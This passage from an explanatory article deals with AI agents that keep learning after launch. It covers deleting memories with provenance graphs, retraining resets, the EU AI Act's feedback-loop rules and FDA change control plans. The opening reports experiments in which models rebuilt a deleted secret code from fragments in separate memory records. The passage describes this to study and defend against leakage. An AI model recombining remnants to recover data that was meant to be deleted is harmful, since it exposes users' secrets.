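The first result is partly built in, because the summary joined the old records word for word and the deletion left it alone. In a more informative second experiment, the code remained only as three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. The bookkeeping agent could similarly rebuild bad advice if it had one note that customers may delete draft invoices and another that sent invoices should be treated like drafts.

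Saleh and colleagues then deleted every summary that had drawn on the secret record and rebuilt each one from the remaining records. After that, no agent in these tests recovered a code. A filter that blocked the agent from saving the code again was less useful, because it couldn't remove what was already in memory.

Complete deletion worked because the software had kept a full list of which records went into each summary. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* describes DeLLM, a memory system designed around this kind of list, called a provenance graph. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compares five ways of deleting a memory and checks the original records and the summaries separately for traces. A company has to start keeping such a list at launch, because if it starts six months later, it can't trace the notes that came from its first customers.

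These tests look for exact secrets, which are easy to score. A mistaken habit is harder to find, because an agent may follow it without repeating the words of the original note. The models' weights also stayed fixed. If the company had retrained its agent on the bad ticket, deleting the ticket from the memory bank would not have undone the change to the weights.

### Starting again with the same tickets

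A reset is the last resort. In a partial reset, the company might clear the agent's notes and have it write new ones from the original tickets. In a full reset, the company would also return the weights to their launch version and retrain them on all the ratings so far, in mixed order, so that the first customers' ratings count no more than anyone else's.

Resets worked well in simulated robots and video games, but performance dropped temporarily after each one. Customers would notice such a drop, so a company should retrain a copy and switch to it once it has caught up. Meta does something similar by training every version of its social chatbot from the same base model, although it hasn't reported how the chatbot would have developed otherwise.

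A reset can't supply evidence that the company never collected. If early ratings led the agent to stop giving long answers, the retrained agent has no recent ratings of long answers to learn from, unless the company sends some long answers to randomly chosen customers. A reset also doesn't change customers' habits.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has a rule about feedback loops, but it probably wouldn't cover the bookkeeping agent. The rule applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade students or serve as safety components in certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of possibly biased outputs" influencing the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any feedback loops that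 remain.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. But changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the developer fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, according to the paragraph reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes.

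CERRE's analysis, part of a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to, warns that the exception may no longer apply if learning takes the system outside the range of risks in the original assessment. In one of its examples, an employer regularly retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. Each update is routine, but together they may shift how the tool treats different groups of applicants. In another example, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, and the system's developer releases a routine update that follows an agreed plan and improves the scores. A second system that uses the scores to set its alarms may then work less well, even though nobody has changed it.

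Developers can also partly control how often they face a new assessment, because they decide how broadly to describe their future changes. A broad description allows more learning without further checks but also gives an early bias more room to grow.

These rules don't apply yet. An amending regulation of July 8, 2026, published on EUR-Lex, moved the start of the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their designs later change significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The provision doesn't mention learning from use, so it is unclear whether drifting far from its original behaviour would count as a significant change in a system's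 design.

Another part of the amendment may help developers find feedback loops sooner. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it allows developers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct serious bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This also applies to systems that are not high-risk. The amendment has been in force since July 27, 2026.

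None of these provisions mentions early inputs. Article 15 covers one way they can gain lasting influence, which is when a system's biased outputs affect what it learns next. It wouldn't clearly cover a harmless preference of the first users that every later version inherits, or a network that has become worse at learning. Two developers could also follow the same plan for future changes exactly and still end up with different systems because their first customers were different.

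### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on future updates in advance. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Once the agency has authorised a change control plan, the maker can carry out the updates in it without a new application for each one.

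FDA slides list three parts a plan should include. The description of modifications sets out what will change. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change, and the impact assessment evaluates the effects. For software that looks for strokes in brain scans, the description might say the maker will retrain it every quarter on new scans. The protocol might require each version to find at least as many strokes as the previous one on a fixed set of test scans, and the impact assessment might cover what happens if the new scans come mostly from one type of scanner.

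An early example is a program that uses AI to guide people taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA announced on February 7, 2020 that it had authorised the program, and noted that the maker had used such a plan.

So far, makers have mostly used these plans for updates they prepare and release themselves. In November 2024 Jessica Paulsen of the FDA said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported, although it had authorised plans for other AI devices. A device that learns continuously in each hospital would be harder to cover, because its maker would have to describe in advance how it might change in places with different patients.

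The three parts of a plan cover future changes in general and don't single out early inputs, but a maker could still use them to guard against early lock-in. The protocol could forbid retraining until scans have arrived from, say, twenty hospitals of different kinds, and it could require comparing each new version with the original as well as the previous one. According to another FDA presentation, a device must remain safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A maker that keeps a copy of the original version can therefore go back to a safe one.
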